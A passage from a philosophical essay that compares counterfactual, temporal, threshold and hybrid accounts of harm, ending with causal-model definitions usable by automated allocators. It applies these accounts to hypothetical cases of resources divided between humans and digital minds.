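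The causal account therefore needs a different theory of causation. *What it means for an event to harm* assumes that simple counterfactual theories are false, arguing that rival theories match common sense better. One alternative is structural causal models, which represent causes as equations linking variables. The assumption is reasonable for A and B, since an auditor could trace the 800 units from A's order to wherever they went. It helps less in the market, where nobody could trace a particular unit to a particular bid if the loss depended only on whether 4,000 firms took part.

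Eli Pitcovski has tried to analyse harm in terms of explanation instead of causation. Risberg, Carlson and Johansson (2024), in *Pitcovski's explanation-based account of harm*, argue that his account faces a dilemma over when an event explains why some state does not obtain. If A's cut explains why humans lack 1,000 units only if they would otherwise have had them, then it does not explain the lack, because B would have caused the same loss. If explanation does not require this, they argue, the account runs into other problems.

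Causal accounts also need a baseline for judging whether a person is worse off. A's cut left humans no worse off than they would have been a day later without it, but worse off than they were the day before. A causal account that uses this earlier state as its baseline can leave the back-up cause out of the comparison.

### What the excuse removes

When an allocator says that a loss would have happened anyway, it may mean that it did no harm, that it is not responsible, or that it owes less. The excuse is strongest as a denial of harm, because on the counterfactual account A did almost none. But humans have still lost 800 units, and Jedenheim Edling thinks there cannot be a harm without a harmer.

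As a denial of responsibility, the excuse would clear too many people. If A and B issued their orders at the same moment, each could use it, and nobody would be responsible for a loss that two allocators deliberately imposed. In the market case, 5,000 firms could use it. Norcross makes a related point about the assassin at the soda machine, which is that we do not generally excuse someone's conduct because somebody else created the opportunity for it.

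People's judgments about harm may partly be judgments about blame. Suppose a man is about to drink poison, but something else kills him first. Feit notes that we are much less inclined to say it harmed him if it was a freak electrical discharge than if it was an assassin. Hanna likewise thinks people are more ready to call an act harmful if they believe it is wrong. If so, A could have acted wrongly without doing much harm. Feit questions the usual view that there are strong reasons against harming as such. Without such reasons, the objection to A's conduct would have to rest on something else, such as a right that A violated. *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) argues that an earlier version of this defence, which gives harm a smaller role in moral theory, fails.

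If compensation should put people where they would have been without the wrong, A owes humans for one day, B owes them nothing, and humans bear the rest of the loss themselves. Holding A and B jointly liable would cover the full 800 units, but B may only have made a plan. An equal division among the 5,000 firms would come to 0.16 units each.

Any reduction also depends on how likely B was to act. If the chance was 90%, the expected loss to humans from A's cut was 80 units, ignoring the one day. Adam Wingårdh argues in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) that in most standard cases of harm, it is neither true that the victim would otherwise have been better off nor true that they would not have been. Hanna has some sympathy with a similar view about free choices but thinks we can still talk about what an agent would probably have done. If an allocator wants less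 loss counted against it because of a rival's plan, it should therefore have to show how likely the plan was to go ahead.

The 800 units A took still exist, so A can return them as well as pay compensation, which isn't possible with a death. B's plan may reduce the compensation A owes, but it doesn't entitle A to keep the units. If B is still waiting, returning them would help humans for only a day unless somebody also stopped B.

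## Worse off than before

On the temporal account, a person is harmed if and only if they are worse off than before, and the harm is as large as the drop in their well-being. When allocator A cuts humans' share from 1,000 units to 200, we can tell they have lost 800 units without knowing allocator B's plans.

Few philosophers accept this account. Zhou (2021), in *What it means to suffer harm*, defends it but calls it the most unpopular one available. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, rejects it but finds it attractive that the account avoids counterfactuals, which have caused trouble in other parts of philosophy. The account would also be easier to apply to allocators than a counterfactual one, because an auditor can look up what humans held last year but can only estimate what a rival would have left them.

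### Harm as a change for the worse

Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, argued that an event harms a person only if it causes one of their interests to fall below its previous level. An interest is a component of a person's good, such as health or freedom of movement. Perry offers this as a necessary condition, so some setbacks to interests may not be harms.

One of Perry's examples comes from a 1927 Wisconsin lawsuit, in which two fires joined and burned down a house that either would have destroyed alone. In Perry's version, one fire burns the house and uses up the fuel in the path of the other, which would otherwise have arrived at exactly the same moment. This is another case of preemption, and Perry thinks the first fire plainly harmed the owner, though the counterfactual account implies that it did not.

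Perry treats compensation separately and broadly accepts the counterfactual test that courts often apply to it. But the Wisconsin court made an exception for cases where someone had wrongfully started the other fire. The defendant was then fully liable, but would have owed nothing if the other fire had been natural. Perry thinks one could argue the same when the second fire never reaches the house, because otherwise the owner would get nothing for a loss that one wrongdoer or another was bound to cause. By that reasoning, A would owe humans all 800 units if B's plan was also wrongful, but perhaps only a day's worth if the back-up cause was an earthquake.

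*What it means for an event to harm*, a more recent paper, applies the same baseline to events. On its account, an event harms a person if and only if it causes them to be worse off than before. The account concerns harm in some respect, not overall harm.

### From 100 units to 200

Humans in the numerical case are not harmed if harm is judged by their absolute holding, because they have gained 100 units. They never had the 1,000 units the allocator announced, so they cannot have lost them.

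Perry discusses a similar case from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, in which a negligent doctor improves a patient's condition, but less than she should have. Feinberg held that she harmed the patient. Perry thinks she only failed to benefit him as much as she had a duty to. An allocator that owed humans 10% of the economy and gave them 2% could likewise have broken a duty without harming them.

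The philosopher Seana Shiffrin objects to letting the past matter in this way. If one person rises to a certain level and another falls to it, the temporal account implies that only the second is harmed, though they are now equally well off. Perry accepts this implication. Suppose someone eases one patient's severe schizophrenia and someone else worsens another's mild case, leaving both equally ill. In his view, the second patient has been harmed. Michael Rabenberg's *Harm* (2015) supports Perry with another example. A magician who gives someone who has lost an arm a new one that often hurts doesn't harm them, but a magician who gives them a perfect arm and later makes it hurt does.

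Shiffrin's other version is harder to answer. Suppose one group of humans falls from 1,000 units to 900, while another of the same size rises from 30 to 35 but still lacks the 40 it needs to subsist. Only the first group is harmed on the temporal account, yet the second has a far more urgent claim to help. Perry replies that priority may belong to serious evils such as illness, however they came about, rather than to harm as such. If so, an allocator that has harmed nobody may still deserve serious blame.

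### Slowed declines and blocked rises

The best-known objection to the temporal account concerns a patient who is getting worse. In Immerman's version, a doctor's treatment slows the decline but can't stop it. The patient is worse off after the treatment than before, so a before-and-after test implies that the treatment harmed him. Immerman points out that medical researchers avoid this mistake by comparing treated patients with untreated ones. Similarly, if human holdings were already falling from 100 units to 50 and an allocator held them at 80, it would be absurd to blame the allocator for the 20-unit loss.

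In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh (2022) answers that the temporal account is only about whether someone has suffered harm, not who harmed them. The patient has suffered harm, but the disease caused it. Immerman accepts that requiring the event to cause the decline gives the same result. He then gives a case in which that requirement isn't enough. Somebody pushes you out of the path of a car, and you skin your knee. The push made you worse off than you were a moment before, but it benefited you overall.

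A defender of the before-and-after baseline can say that the push harmed you in one respect but was justified. Perry says much the same about a rescuer who has to break someone's arm to save their life. Now suppose an allocator takes 20 of the humans' 100 units because a rival would otherwise have taken 50. On this view the allocator has harmed them, and it can justify the harm only by comparing the 80 units they have with the 50 they would have had. The defender therefore still needs the counterfactual to justify the harm, though not to identify it.

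The temporal account also has trouble with people who are kept from becoming better off. Suppose ordinary growth is about to raise humans from 100 units to 150, and an allocator diverts the extra 50 to digital minds. Humans still have 100, so on this account they have not been harmed, even if the allocator does the same every year and keeps them at 100 forever.

Perry suggests, very tentatively, that blocking a patient's recovery may count as worsening the patient's condition, because it interferes with the body's natural potential to heal. He calls this "slippery ground", since anyone who would have been better off can be said to have had some potential. He also means a potential that belongs to the nature of the being affected. Economic growth depends on institutions and on what millions of people decide to do, so it hardly qualifies.

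Unruh has a different answer for the patient, who spends longer worse off than he was before he fell ill. But humans who have never had 150 units have no earlier level to recover. They are more like Bob in another of her examples, whom Ann prevents from buying a lottery ticket that would have won. Unruh says Bob is not harmed, though Ann may have acted wrongly by actively preventing a benefit. If Ann had instead persuaded him to put the money into his pension, he would have missed the same prize, and few people would call that harm. Unruh's view seems right about a single ticket but is less convincing about an allocator that takes all of every year's growth.

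Matthew Hanser's event-based view deals with such cases more directly. On his view, a person suffers harm by losing a basic good or being prevented from receiving one. Resources are presumably means to basic goods, so whether the allocator harmed humans depends on what they would have done with the diverted 50 units. The allocator harmed people if the units would have paid for treatment that restored their sight, but it may not have if the units would have paid for larger houses.

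But to decide whether someone was prevented from receiving a good, we again have to ask what they would otherwise have received. We would also have to distinguish preventing people from receiving a good from merely not giving it to them. An allocator that intercepts growth already on its way to humans seems to prevent them from receiving it, while one that keeps units it might have given them doesn't. *In Defense of the State-Based Account of Harming* (Lee 2017) argues that Hanser's events count as harms only because they cause people to be in a harmed state. If this is right, we still need a baseline for that state.

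### When to start counting

For a single event, the obvious starting point is the moment before it. But an allocator's policy might run for decades, and its record could look very different depending on the starting date.

Measured from before digital minds arrived, humans have gained 100 units. Measured from just after the announcement, their holding has grown by the same amount, because the announcement gave them no resources. But it might have given them a claim they could sell. Suppose buyers thought there was an even chance that humans would get 1,000 units or stay at 100. Humans could then have sold everything they had, including their claim to the announced tenth, for about 550 units. Once the allocator gave them 200, they would be 350 poorer than on the day after the announcement.

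In his account of harm, Perry separates core interests, such as health and autonomy, from secondary interests, which matter because they help protect the core ones. He counts the interest in having a promise kept as secondary. If someone promises you that they will do a pirouette and doesn't, and you neither rely on the promise nor learn that it was broken, they have violated your right but not harmed you. So the disappointed expectation is not itself a harm, even if it causes distress. The fall in the market price is more plausibly a harm, since humans could have exchanged the claim for things they needed.

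Measuring harm from the peak gives the strangest results. Suppose humans rise from 100 units to 300 for a single year and then have 200 for the next forty. They have lost 100 units from the peak, though they are still twice as rich as at the start. Unruh suggests a deliberately simple measure, which multiplies the size of a loss by the time it remains unrecovered. If we apply it to resources instead of well-being, the one good year would produce a harm of 4,000 unit-years. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg have objected that her account misclassifies temporary benefits, as Unruh acknowledges in a later reply.

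Defenders of the causal version can assess the rise and the fall separately, saying that whatever caused the rise benefited humans and whatever caused the fall harmed them. This is sensible if the two causes were separate events, such as a good harvest and a new tax. But if the allocator announced at the outset that the extra 100 units were a one-year loan, it seems odd to say that it harmed humans by taking the units back.

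### Losing a share

All of these starting dates concern absolute holdings. The human share fell from 100% to 2%, which is a decline by any before-and-after test. If having a large share is itself one of a person's interests, humans could have suffered harm while becoming twice as rich. Perry denies that harms and benefits to different interests can be added up into one overall interest, so the extra 100 units would not cancel that harm.

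A smaller share can matter because it can mean less control. A founder with 60% of a company's votes may be left with 10% after it issues new stock. Her stock may be worth more than before, but she has lost control of the company. If a distant colony of digital minds that never dealt with humans doubled the size of the whole economy, the human share would halve, but it is hard to see how any human would be worse off. A share therefore looks like one of Perry's secondary interests, in that it matters because of the power or goods it secures.

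Humans might also have lost options. Perry discusses Feinberg's example of a model who would have won a million dollars at a pageant if kidnappers hadn't kept her from it. Feinberg thought she was no worse off than before. Perry answers that she had the option of entering and lost it. Similarly, if digital minds claim sunlight and land that had been open to everyone, humans lose the option of claiming them, even while their holdings rise. This seems to be the best argument that humans suffer a loss on a before-and-after test. However, how serious the loss is depends on what humans would have done with the sunlight and land. Almost any missed benefit can also be redescribed as a lost option.

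Treating a smaller share as a harm in itself would also awkwardly imply that digital minds harm humans merely by producing more for themselves. Shiffrin already finds it troubling that, on comparative accounts, redistributing undeserved goods harms the people who lose them. Rabenberg's *Harm* accepts that redistribution harms them and adds that it may be justifiable. But those people lose something they had, whereas humans in this case would keep what they had.

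### Humanity's share and each person's holding

Suppose the humans in the numerical case are ten people with ten units each. Then 9,990 digital minds arrive, and the economy grows to 10,000 units. If every human kept their ten units, humanity's share would still fall to 1%, even though nobody had taken anything from them.

Totals can also conceal losses. If the human population had grown from ten to forty while its holding rose from 100 units to 200, humanity would have twice as much and each person half as much. To tell whether anyone has been harmed on the temporal account, we have to follow individuals over time. Humanity as a whole also persists across generations, but anyone who says it is worse off because it has lost its place in the economy would have to explain how that can be true when none of its members is worse off.

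People born after digital minds arrive have never been part of a humanity that held everything, so they cannot have lost that position. (Some of them might not have existed under a different policy, which raises a separate problem.) People born after a real cut have not lost anything either. If A reduces humans from 1,000 units to 200, a child born the next day starts life at 200. Unruh discusses a similar case, a patient born with a painful condition who has never been better off, and finds it deeply troubling for the temporal account. She therefore adds that a person also suffers harm if their life is going badly, whatever it was like before.

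Her addition would not stop an allocator that was willing to wait. Suppose it wants to reduce humans from 200 units to 50. It lets everyone alive keep what they have, takes it back when they die, and gives each newborn a quarter as much. After a lifetime, humans have 50 units between them, and none has ever had less than before. They also have more than the 40 units they need to subsist, so their lives need not be going badly. Defenders of the temporal account can say that the allocator treated the newborns unfairly or broke a duty to them, but not that it harmed them.

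## Badly off by a fixed standard

The newborns who start life with a quarter of what their parents had have not lost anything, and it may not be true that they would otherwise have had more. A policy that changes people's jobs and homes also changes who meets whom and when couples conceive, so after a few generations hardly anyone alive would have been born under a different policy. If their lives are worth living, the policy hasn't left them worse off than they would have been, because without it they would never have existed.

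This is the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous in the 1980s. It defeats the counterfactual account, and the temporal account doesn't help with people who have been badly off since birth. Non-comparative accounts avoid the problem because on these accounts an event harms someone if it puts them in a bad state, whatever the alternatives were.

### States that are bad in themselves

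Harman (2009), in *Harming as Causing Harm*, holds that you harm someone if you cause them pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. She thinks these states are bad in themselves, and suggests that a bad state is worse in some way than the normal healthy state for a member of the species. That normal state is still a baseline, as she acknowledged in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?* (2004), but it doesn't depend on what the agent would otherwise have done or what the victim used to have.

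A surgeon who removes a swollen appendix cuts the patient open and causes pain. Harman accepts that the surgeon harms the patient, and says the operation is permissible because it prevents a greater harm. A larger benefit would not by itself justify the cut.

Seana Shiffrin made a similar point in a 1999 paper. She imagines a rich man who wants to share his wealth with the people of a neighbouring island, who are already comfortable and whom he cannot contact. He flies over and drops cubes of gold worth $5 million each, and one breaks a man's arm. The injured man keeps the gold and agrees that he is better off overall, but Shiffrin thinks the donor has harmed him and owes him compensation. In *Harm and Its Moral Significance* (2012), she says the same of a patient harmed by an operation that gives her a benefit she never agreed to. The patient can demand compensation even if she is glad of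 the benefit, whereas someone can't if a rescuer injured them to save them from something worse.

The story is good evidence that wealth doesn't cancel an injury, but weaker evidence against comparative accounts. The man's arm was healthy before the gold fell and would have stayed healthy without it, so anyone who assesses harm one respect at a time can count the broken arm as a harm by either comparison. Likewise, if the growth that doubled human holdings had also poisoned the water, the extra 100 units would not cancel the poisoning, but a smaller share is not obviously an injury.

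In Shiffrin's own account, a harm is a condition so foreign to a person that it conflicts with their will or creates a severe gulf between their will and the condition. People in pain have to endure something they don't want, and death ends their ability to carry out any choice.

### Two hundred units and a threshold of forty

In the numerical case, we can take subsistence, 40 units, as the line below which humans are badly off. They hold 200, so by this standard the division doesn't harm them. If the economy grew to a billion units while they still held 200, their share would fall to 0.00002%, but the division still wouldn't harm them. The announced tenth and the fallback plan don't change this result either.

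The threshold also simplifies the case of the rival allocators. If allocator A cuts humans to 30 units, it puts them in a bad state, even if allocator B would have done so the next day. We still need a theory of causation on which A's cut, and not B's plan, is the cause. Harman assumes that an action causes whatever would not have happened without it, but accepts that preemption cases involve other kinds of causes. Shiffrin adds that back-up causes can matter when we must harm one of two people. If one of them would suffer the same harm anyway, we have a reason to spare the other.

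But if A cuts humans from 1,000 units to 200, the threshold account implies that A hasn't harmed them, whereas the temporal account implies that it has.

### People who would not otherwise exist

Harman's main example is a woman with a temporary condition. If she conceives now, her child will be blind, and if she waits three months, she will have a different child who can see. Conceiving now gives the blind child a life worth living, but Harman thinks it also harms the child by causing the blindness. The good things in the child's life can't justify the harm, because waiting would give similar good things to somebody else.

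Hanser, in *Harming and Procreating*, asks whether an account of harming can cover parents like these as well as governments that expose future people to radiation. In earlier work he said that such a mother isn't responsible for the circumstances that cause the defect. Harman replies that we can have a reason not to act even when something outside our control will make the result bad. Her reply seems right for allocators too, since an allocator that did not cause a shortage still has a reason not to bring people into it.

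Nobody knows whether a large policy, such as lax storage of nuclear waste, will lead to more people existing or fewer. Harman argues that there is about an even chance of fewer, in which case the benefits of existing give no reason to adopt the policy, and adopting it is wrong. She thinks that an even chance of acting wrongly is enough reason to refrain. This argument works if refraining is safe, but an allocator's alternatives would probably all leave some future people in pain, so the allocator would have to compare how many people each policy harms and how badly.

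Parfit thought we should explain the wrong without appealing to harm, by saying that the world is worse although nobody in it is worse off. Harman calls this the impersonal explanation and rejects it because the harm itself seems to make such policies wrong. Her objection is convincing when future people get cancer from leaking waste, or when an allocator gives newborns 30 units. But suppose the allocator gives them 50, when different newborns could have had 200. Nobody is below the threshold, so on a non-comparative account nobody is harmed, but the impersonal explanation still implies that something has gone wrong. The non-identity problem therefore supports non-comparative accounts only where the people created are badly off.

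### An equal income below subsistence

An equal basic income could push humans below the threshold without anyone intending it. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, a government pays everyone such an income because AI has taken people's jobs. As digital minds multiply, the payment shrinks towards what one of them needs.

In the numerical case, let r be the number of digital minds for each human. If the government divides the whole economy of 10,000 units equally, humans together get 10,000 / (1 + r), which falls to the human subsistence level of 40 when r is 249. For eight billion humans, that is about two trillion digital minds. If there were one digital mind for each human at first and their number doubled every month, the payment would fall below human subsistence in just under eight months. If the government paid out only a quarter of the economy, the payment would fall below subsistence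 at about 62 digital minds for each human.

These figures assume that the economy stays the same size as digital minds multiply. Suppose instead that it starts at 100 units and each digital mind adds the same amount, so that it reaches 10,000 units when there are 999 digital minds per human. Each group of digital minds as numerous as humanity then adds about 9.9 units. With r digital minds per human, the equal payment is (100 + 9.9r) / (1 + r), which falls below 40 when r reaches 2. Each group would have to add at least 40 units to keep the payment above 40 indefinitely.

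Paying people according to need would postpone the problem. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that sustains a human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. A digital mind would then need a 120th of what a human needs, and 10,000 units could keep every human alive along with 29,880 digital minds per human. But if the government instead tried to buy as much life as possible with each unit, the money would go to digital minds, as Shulman and Bostrom say of a stipend rationed by benefit, because the sum that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind alive for a year.

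They also consider limits on reproduction. They suggest that if humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor, governments would probably issue permits or make parents post a bond to cover each child's needs. They think similar rules for digital minds may be acceptable. In the first version of the calculation, a quota of 249 per human would be enough.

If the basic income is all that humans have, a non-comparative account implies that they are harmed once that income falls below 40 units, however large the economy has become. The account doesn't determine whether the government harmed them by insisting on equal payments or the makers of the extra minds harmed them by making the copies.

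### Better off but still badly off

Suppose humans have no income and an allocator starts paying them 30 units. They are still below subsistence, but it would be absurd to say the payment harmed them.

Harman discusses a medical version of this objection, which she adapts from Hanser. A surgeon removes some of the fatty tissue covering a patient's retina, which improves the patient's sight from severely impaired to mildly impaired. The surgeon has caused the milder impairment, which is a bad state. Harman replies that he has not caused the patient to be visually impaired, because the patient already was, so he doesn't meet her condition for harming. By the same reasoning, an allocator that gives 30 units to people who had nothing does not cause them to be destitute.

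Harman then has to deal with an angry man in a bar who hits somebody with a broken bottle and makes the victim's mild impairment worse. The man has plainly harmed the victim, but he hasn't caused him to be impaired either, since the victim already was. Harman therefore adds that you also harm someone if you cause them to be in a particular bad state "rather than in a better state." This gives the right answer, but it brings comparison back. An allocator that cuts a starving population from 30 units to 20 harms it because 20 is less than 30. A defender of the account still has to say whether the better state is the earlier one or the one that would have followed otherwise.

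Rabenberg's *Harm* argues that the reply doesn't cover every case, since a magician can replace someone's lost arm with a painful one without harming them. Rabenberg thinks the mistake is to treat being harmed as a condition. If Bob was sad on his way to the store, he was in a certain condition, but if he was harmed on the way, something happened to him. We therefore need to know how a bad state came about before we can call it a harm.

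### Worse off but still well off

The opposite objection matters more for humans with 200 units. Rabenberg's examples are a billionaire who loses $1,000 and a genius whose brain injury leaves them with average intelligence. Neither ends up in a bad state with respect to money or intelligence, but he thinks both are harmed.

Shiffrin denies that the billionaire is harmed, and treats this as an advantage of her account. The genius is a harder case, but she allows that a severe loss can be a harm if it leaves someone in circumstances foreign to them, given their expectations and how they see themselves. Humans who had arranged their lives around 1,000 units might therefore count as harmed, while newborns who had never expected more than 200 would not.

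Under an account of harm based on the will, an allocator can also avoid harming people by lowering their hopes first. Rabenberg imagines a man so depressed that he no longer wants anything. Breaking his arm can't conflict with his will, but it obviously harms him. Conversely, a parent who orders a child out of the mud frustrates the child's will without harming her. Harman's list of injuries works better in both cases.

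### Where the line goes

Rabenberg considers giving each part of a person's well-being its own minimum. Shiffrin points out that a single minimum for life as a whole would have an odd result. A billionaire with a broken leg might still be far above it, so the broken leg would not count as a harm. The 40-unit threshold can therefore only show that humans are not harmed through lack of resources, since they might have 200 units and still be in pain or in prison.

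It is also unclear what sets each minimum. Shiffrin objects that Harman's standard of bodily health doesn't explain what is harmful about rape. The standard is also hard to apply to digital minds, which belong to no species. Shulman and Bostrom expect that owners of digital minds might routinely delete mature ones and replace them with newer ones. The designers of such minds would choose what counts as a normal lifespan. If they chose a week, deleting a mind after a week wouldn't be early death by the standard of its kind.

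Whether someone is badly off also depends on their surroundings. Shiffrin notes that deafness was much less of a disadvantage on nineteenth-century Martha's Vineyard, where hearing people also used sign language. Similarly, the minimum resources a person needs to avoid being badly off might rise as others grow richer.

Even with an agreed minimum, we would need a way to rank harms. If we measure harm by the shortfall below a minimum of 40 units, cutting humans from 41 units to 39 is a harm of one unit, while cutting them from 1,000 to 41 is no harm. On the logarithmic curve, the larger cut reduces their well-being about 64 times as much as the smaller one. The minimum is defensible here because people die below subsistence, but it would be much less defensible if it marked the difference between a decent flat and a cramped one.

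Harman's own ranking relies partly on comparison. She thinks deafening a child is worse than conceiving a deaf child, because it also deprives the child of a life with hearing. For the same reason, if two medical programmes would each prevent 1,000 disabilities, she would prefer the one that treats pregnant women over the one that gets women to delay conception. Parfit thought the choice made no moral difference. On Harman's view, an allocator that cuts living people from 100 units to 30 does something worse than one whose policy creates other people with 30, although both groups are 10 units below the standard.

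### Accepting two grounds

Some philosophers combine the two kinds of account because each misses harms that the other includes. In *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh (2024) says that a person suffers harm if and only if they are worse off than before or have negative well-being. The second condition covers people who, like the patient born with a painful condition, have never been better off. The first covers Fanny, an exceptional athlete who takes a drug that makes her less athletic. Her life is still going well, so her decline counts as harm only under the first condition.

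Lukas Meyer, who writes on justice between generations, has defended a different combination. On his disjunctive account, you harm someone if you either leave them worse off than they would have been had you not acted on them at all, or cause their quality of life to fall below a threshold. The two combinations give different results whenever a loss would have happened anyway or an allocator blocks a gain.

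| Case, with the threshold at 40 units | Threshold alone | Threshold or decline | Threshold or counterfactual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans rise from 100 to 200; the fallback was 50 | no harm | no harm | no harm |
| A cuts humans from 1,000 to 200 a day before B would have | no harm | harm | one day's harm |
| An allocator diverts growth and keeps humans at 100 instead of 150 | no harm | no harm | harm |
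| Newborns who would not otherwise exist get 50; their parents had 200 | no harm | no harm | no harm |
| Newborns who would not otherwise exist get 30 | harm | harm | harm |

Adding a second ground helps with the second and third cases, but neither combination covers both. Even if someone accepted all three grounds, the newborns with 50 units would still have no complaint, and the combined account would produce the false positives of each ground. For example, a person pushed out of the path of a car would count as harmed by a skinned knee, as on the temporal account.

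Carlson, Johansson and Risberg have also objected that Unruh's account fails to count death as a harm, presumably because a dead person has no level of well-being. Unruh defends the account. The objection would be serious if an allocator let the basic income fall below subsistence. Harman avoids the objection by including death on her list. Shiffrin suggests that a person's life may outlast their body, so that they can suffer harm after the body no longer exists.

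Another worry is that two conditions joined by "or" may not amount to one concept. Ben Bradley requires an account of harm to identify a core that all harms share. Rabenberg accepts this as a guideline, but he thinks stating the conditions under which people are harmed can be more valuable than just listing harms, even if it doesn't analyse what harm is. That seems a fair standard for the combined accounts, which may help classify cases even if they don't explain why decline and misery both count as harm.

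### Doing without harm

Bradley concluded that moral philosophers should stop using the concept of harm. He wrote that when we look at attempts to explain it, "we find a mess." He considered the counterfactual account the most plausible but thought preemption and omission refuted it, and he saw no widely accepted replacement.

We could describe the numerical case quite fully without mentioning harm, by listing what humans have, what they had before, what they would have had and what the allocator told them to expect. The allocator could then ask which of these facts is a reason to give humans more, and both sides could stop arguing about whether to call the outcome harm. If humans have fewer than 40 units, we can see what is wrong with letting them starve without using that word.

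But Shiffrin argues that people generally have stronger reasons to prevent and relieve harms than to provide benefits of a similar size. If she is right, that difference would remain even if we stopped using the word "harm". We would still need to say which losses have this priority, and the earlier disagreements would arise again over that question.

Other replies try to defend a particular account. Hanna defends the counterfactual account against both of Bradley's objections. Tanya de Villiers-Botha argues in *Harm* (2018) that Hanna's defence fails and that the two problems have the same source. She also rejects Bradley's conclusion in *Harm as Negative Prudential Value* (2020), because she thinks philosophers have not explored non-comparative accounts enough. The objections about billionaires and geniuses give reason to doubt that such an account could cover everything people call harm,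 though it might cover the harms that matter most.

There is also a practical reason to keep trying to define harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, quote Bradley's complaint but note that harm is central to the law and that doctors swear not to do it. An allocator bound by a rule against harming people would have to apply some definition, even if philosophers had not agreed on one.

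## Definitions of harm with a default built in

In 2022, two teams tried to define "harm" so that an automated allocator could calculate it. Their definitions use the same mathematical tool and compare a person's actual outcome with a default that the modeller must supply.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model describes a situation with variables and equations, where each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of the variables that directly affect it. In a model of a lawn, for example, the grass is wet if it rained or if the sprinkler ran, and the sprinkler runs if the soil was dry that morning. The values for the rain and the morning soil come from outside the model. To find out what would have happened without the sprinkler, we replace its equation with "off", keep those values as they were and recalculate the rest.

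This approach replaces the closest possible world of the counterfactual account with a procedure a computer can carry out. People can still disagree about what would have happened, but they have to say which equation they reject.

### A default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn the counterfactual account into a formula. The modeller picks a default action, such as giving a patient no treatment. What actually happened to the patient provides evidence about hidden facts, such as an allergy. Keeping those facts fixed, we replace the actual action with the default and work out how well off the patient would have been. The harm is the expected value of

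max(0, U(default) − U(actual)),

where U is utility, a number for how well off the person is. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1. Compared with no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody, while treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of those it kills would have recovered without it.

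Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default action. The gain is 0.3 for both treatments (0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2), so an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them. To make it prefer treatment 1, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ measures how averse the agent is to causing harm.

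Richens and colleagues argue that heavier penalties for bad outcomes can't replace a penalty for harm. In one example, an AI assistant manages $80 that Alice has invested. It can scale the investment up or down, cancel it and return the $80, or make a clever trade that adds a guaranteed $10 to her return. An assistant that penalises harm heavily enough makes the trade, but one that penalises variance never does, because its objective doesn't distinguish market swings from losses it causes itself. Under mild assumptions about the person's preferences, they also prove that for any objective that depends only on the circumstances, the act and the outcome, some change in how acts lead to outcomes would make pursuing that objective needlessly harmful.

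In the numerical case, the formula gives a harm of 800 units if the default action is to hand over the announced tenth, and a benefit of 150 units if the default is the fallback plan.

The default can also change what a harm-averse allocator does. Suppose it can give humans 200 units for certain or take a gamble with a 60% chance of giving them 400 and a 40% chance of giving them 50, which averages 260. If the certain 200 is the default, the expected harm of the gamble is 40% of 150, or 60 units, so an allocator with λ above 1 turns it down. If the fallback plan is the default, the gamble cannot harm anyone, and the allocator takes it however large λ is.

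### A default utility

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* uses a default utility instead, which is a level of well-being that need not result from any particular act. An act harms a person if it meets conditions H1 and H2, and strictly harms them if it also meets H3:

- **H1.** The person's actual utility is below the default.
- **H2.** The act, rather than some alternative, caused the actual outcome rather than one that would have been better for the person.
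- **H3.** The alternative would not have left the person worse off than they actually are.

H3 adds to H2 because it concerns what would happen if we changed the act and held nothing else fixed. H2 also mentions a better outcome, but its test for causation allows us to hold some variables at their actual values when we change the act. That test comes from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, one of the paper's three authors.

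### Holding the back-up cause still

Halpern's test is designed for cases of preemption, such as Batman's heart attack and the cannonball. In a model that contains only those two events and the death, the heart attack makes no difference to whether Batman dies.

The solution is to add a variable for whether the cannonball kills Batman. The cannonball kills him only if it hits him while his heart is still beating, so the variable's actual value is "no". If we remove the heart attack and hold this variable at "no", Batman lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death. If the default is the utility of being alive, H1 and H2 hold. H3 also holds, because without the heart attack the cannonball would have killed him, which is no worse than what actually happened.

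The same method works for the rival allocators, because B's cut never took effect. If we hold that fact fixed and remove A's cut, humans keep their 1,000 units. With 1,000 units as the default, A strictly harms them.

By contrast, B's useless order, issued the day after A's cut, harmed nobody. If we remove it, humans still have 200 units, whichever variables we hold at their actual values, so the order caused nothing. Theories of plural harm could not distinguish the two orders in this way.

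If A and B act at the same time, neither order counts as a cause by itself, but the two together do. The definition therefore implies, as Feit's basic theory does, that the two orders jointly harm humans. Both also imply that in the market with 5,000 bids, any 1,001 bids together harm humans.

Now suppose B would have cut humans to 150 units instead of 200. A still harms them, but not strictly, because without A's cut they would have been worse off. A can then argue that the harm was justified.

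Richens and colleagues handle preemption with a second version of their formula, which lets the modeller ignore chosen causal routes. If Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have, we ignore the effect of Alice's robbery on Eve, and Alice has harmed Bob. But they don't think we should always ignore such routes. Suppose Alice steals $1 from Bob, which happens to prevent Eve from stealing $2, or suppose she shoots Bob dead to save him from being tortured to death by Eve. These cases have the same causal structure, but Richens and colleagues think that only the theft harms Bob in the relevant sense, so they ignore the route through Eve in the first case and include it in the second. If the default is that Bob is left alone, the definition with H1 to H3 treats both acts as harm but not strict harm.

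### The caddy and the waiter

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* uses the default to distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit them. When Batman keeps the golf clubs he would otherwise have given Robin, H2 holds because his decision leaves Robin without them. But nothing in the story entitles Robin to expect clubs. If the default is that Robin has no clubs, H1 fails and Batman hasn't harmed him.

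Suppose, however, that Batman is a professional golfer and Robin has been his reliable caddy for years. At the start of every season, Batman has bought Robin a set of clubs. It now seems plausible that the default is for Robin to get clubs. If so, Batman harms him by keeping them.

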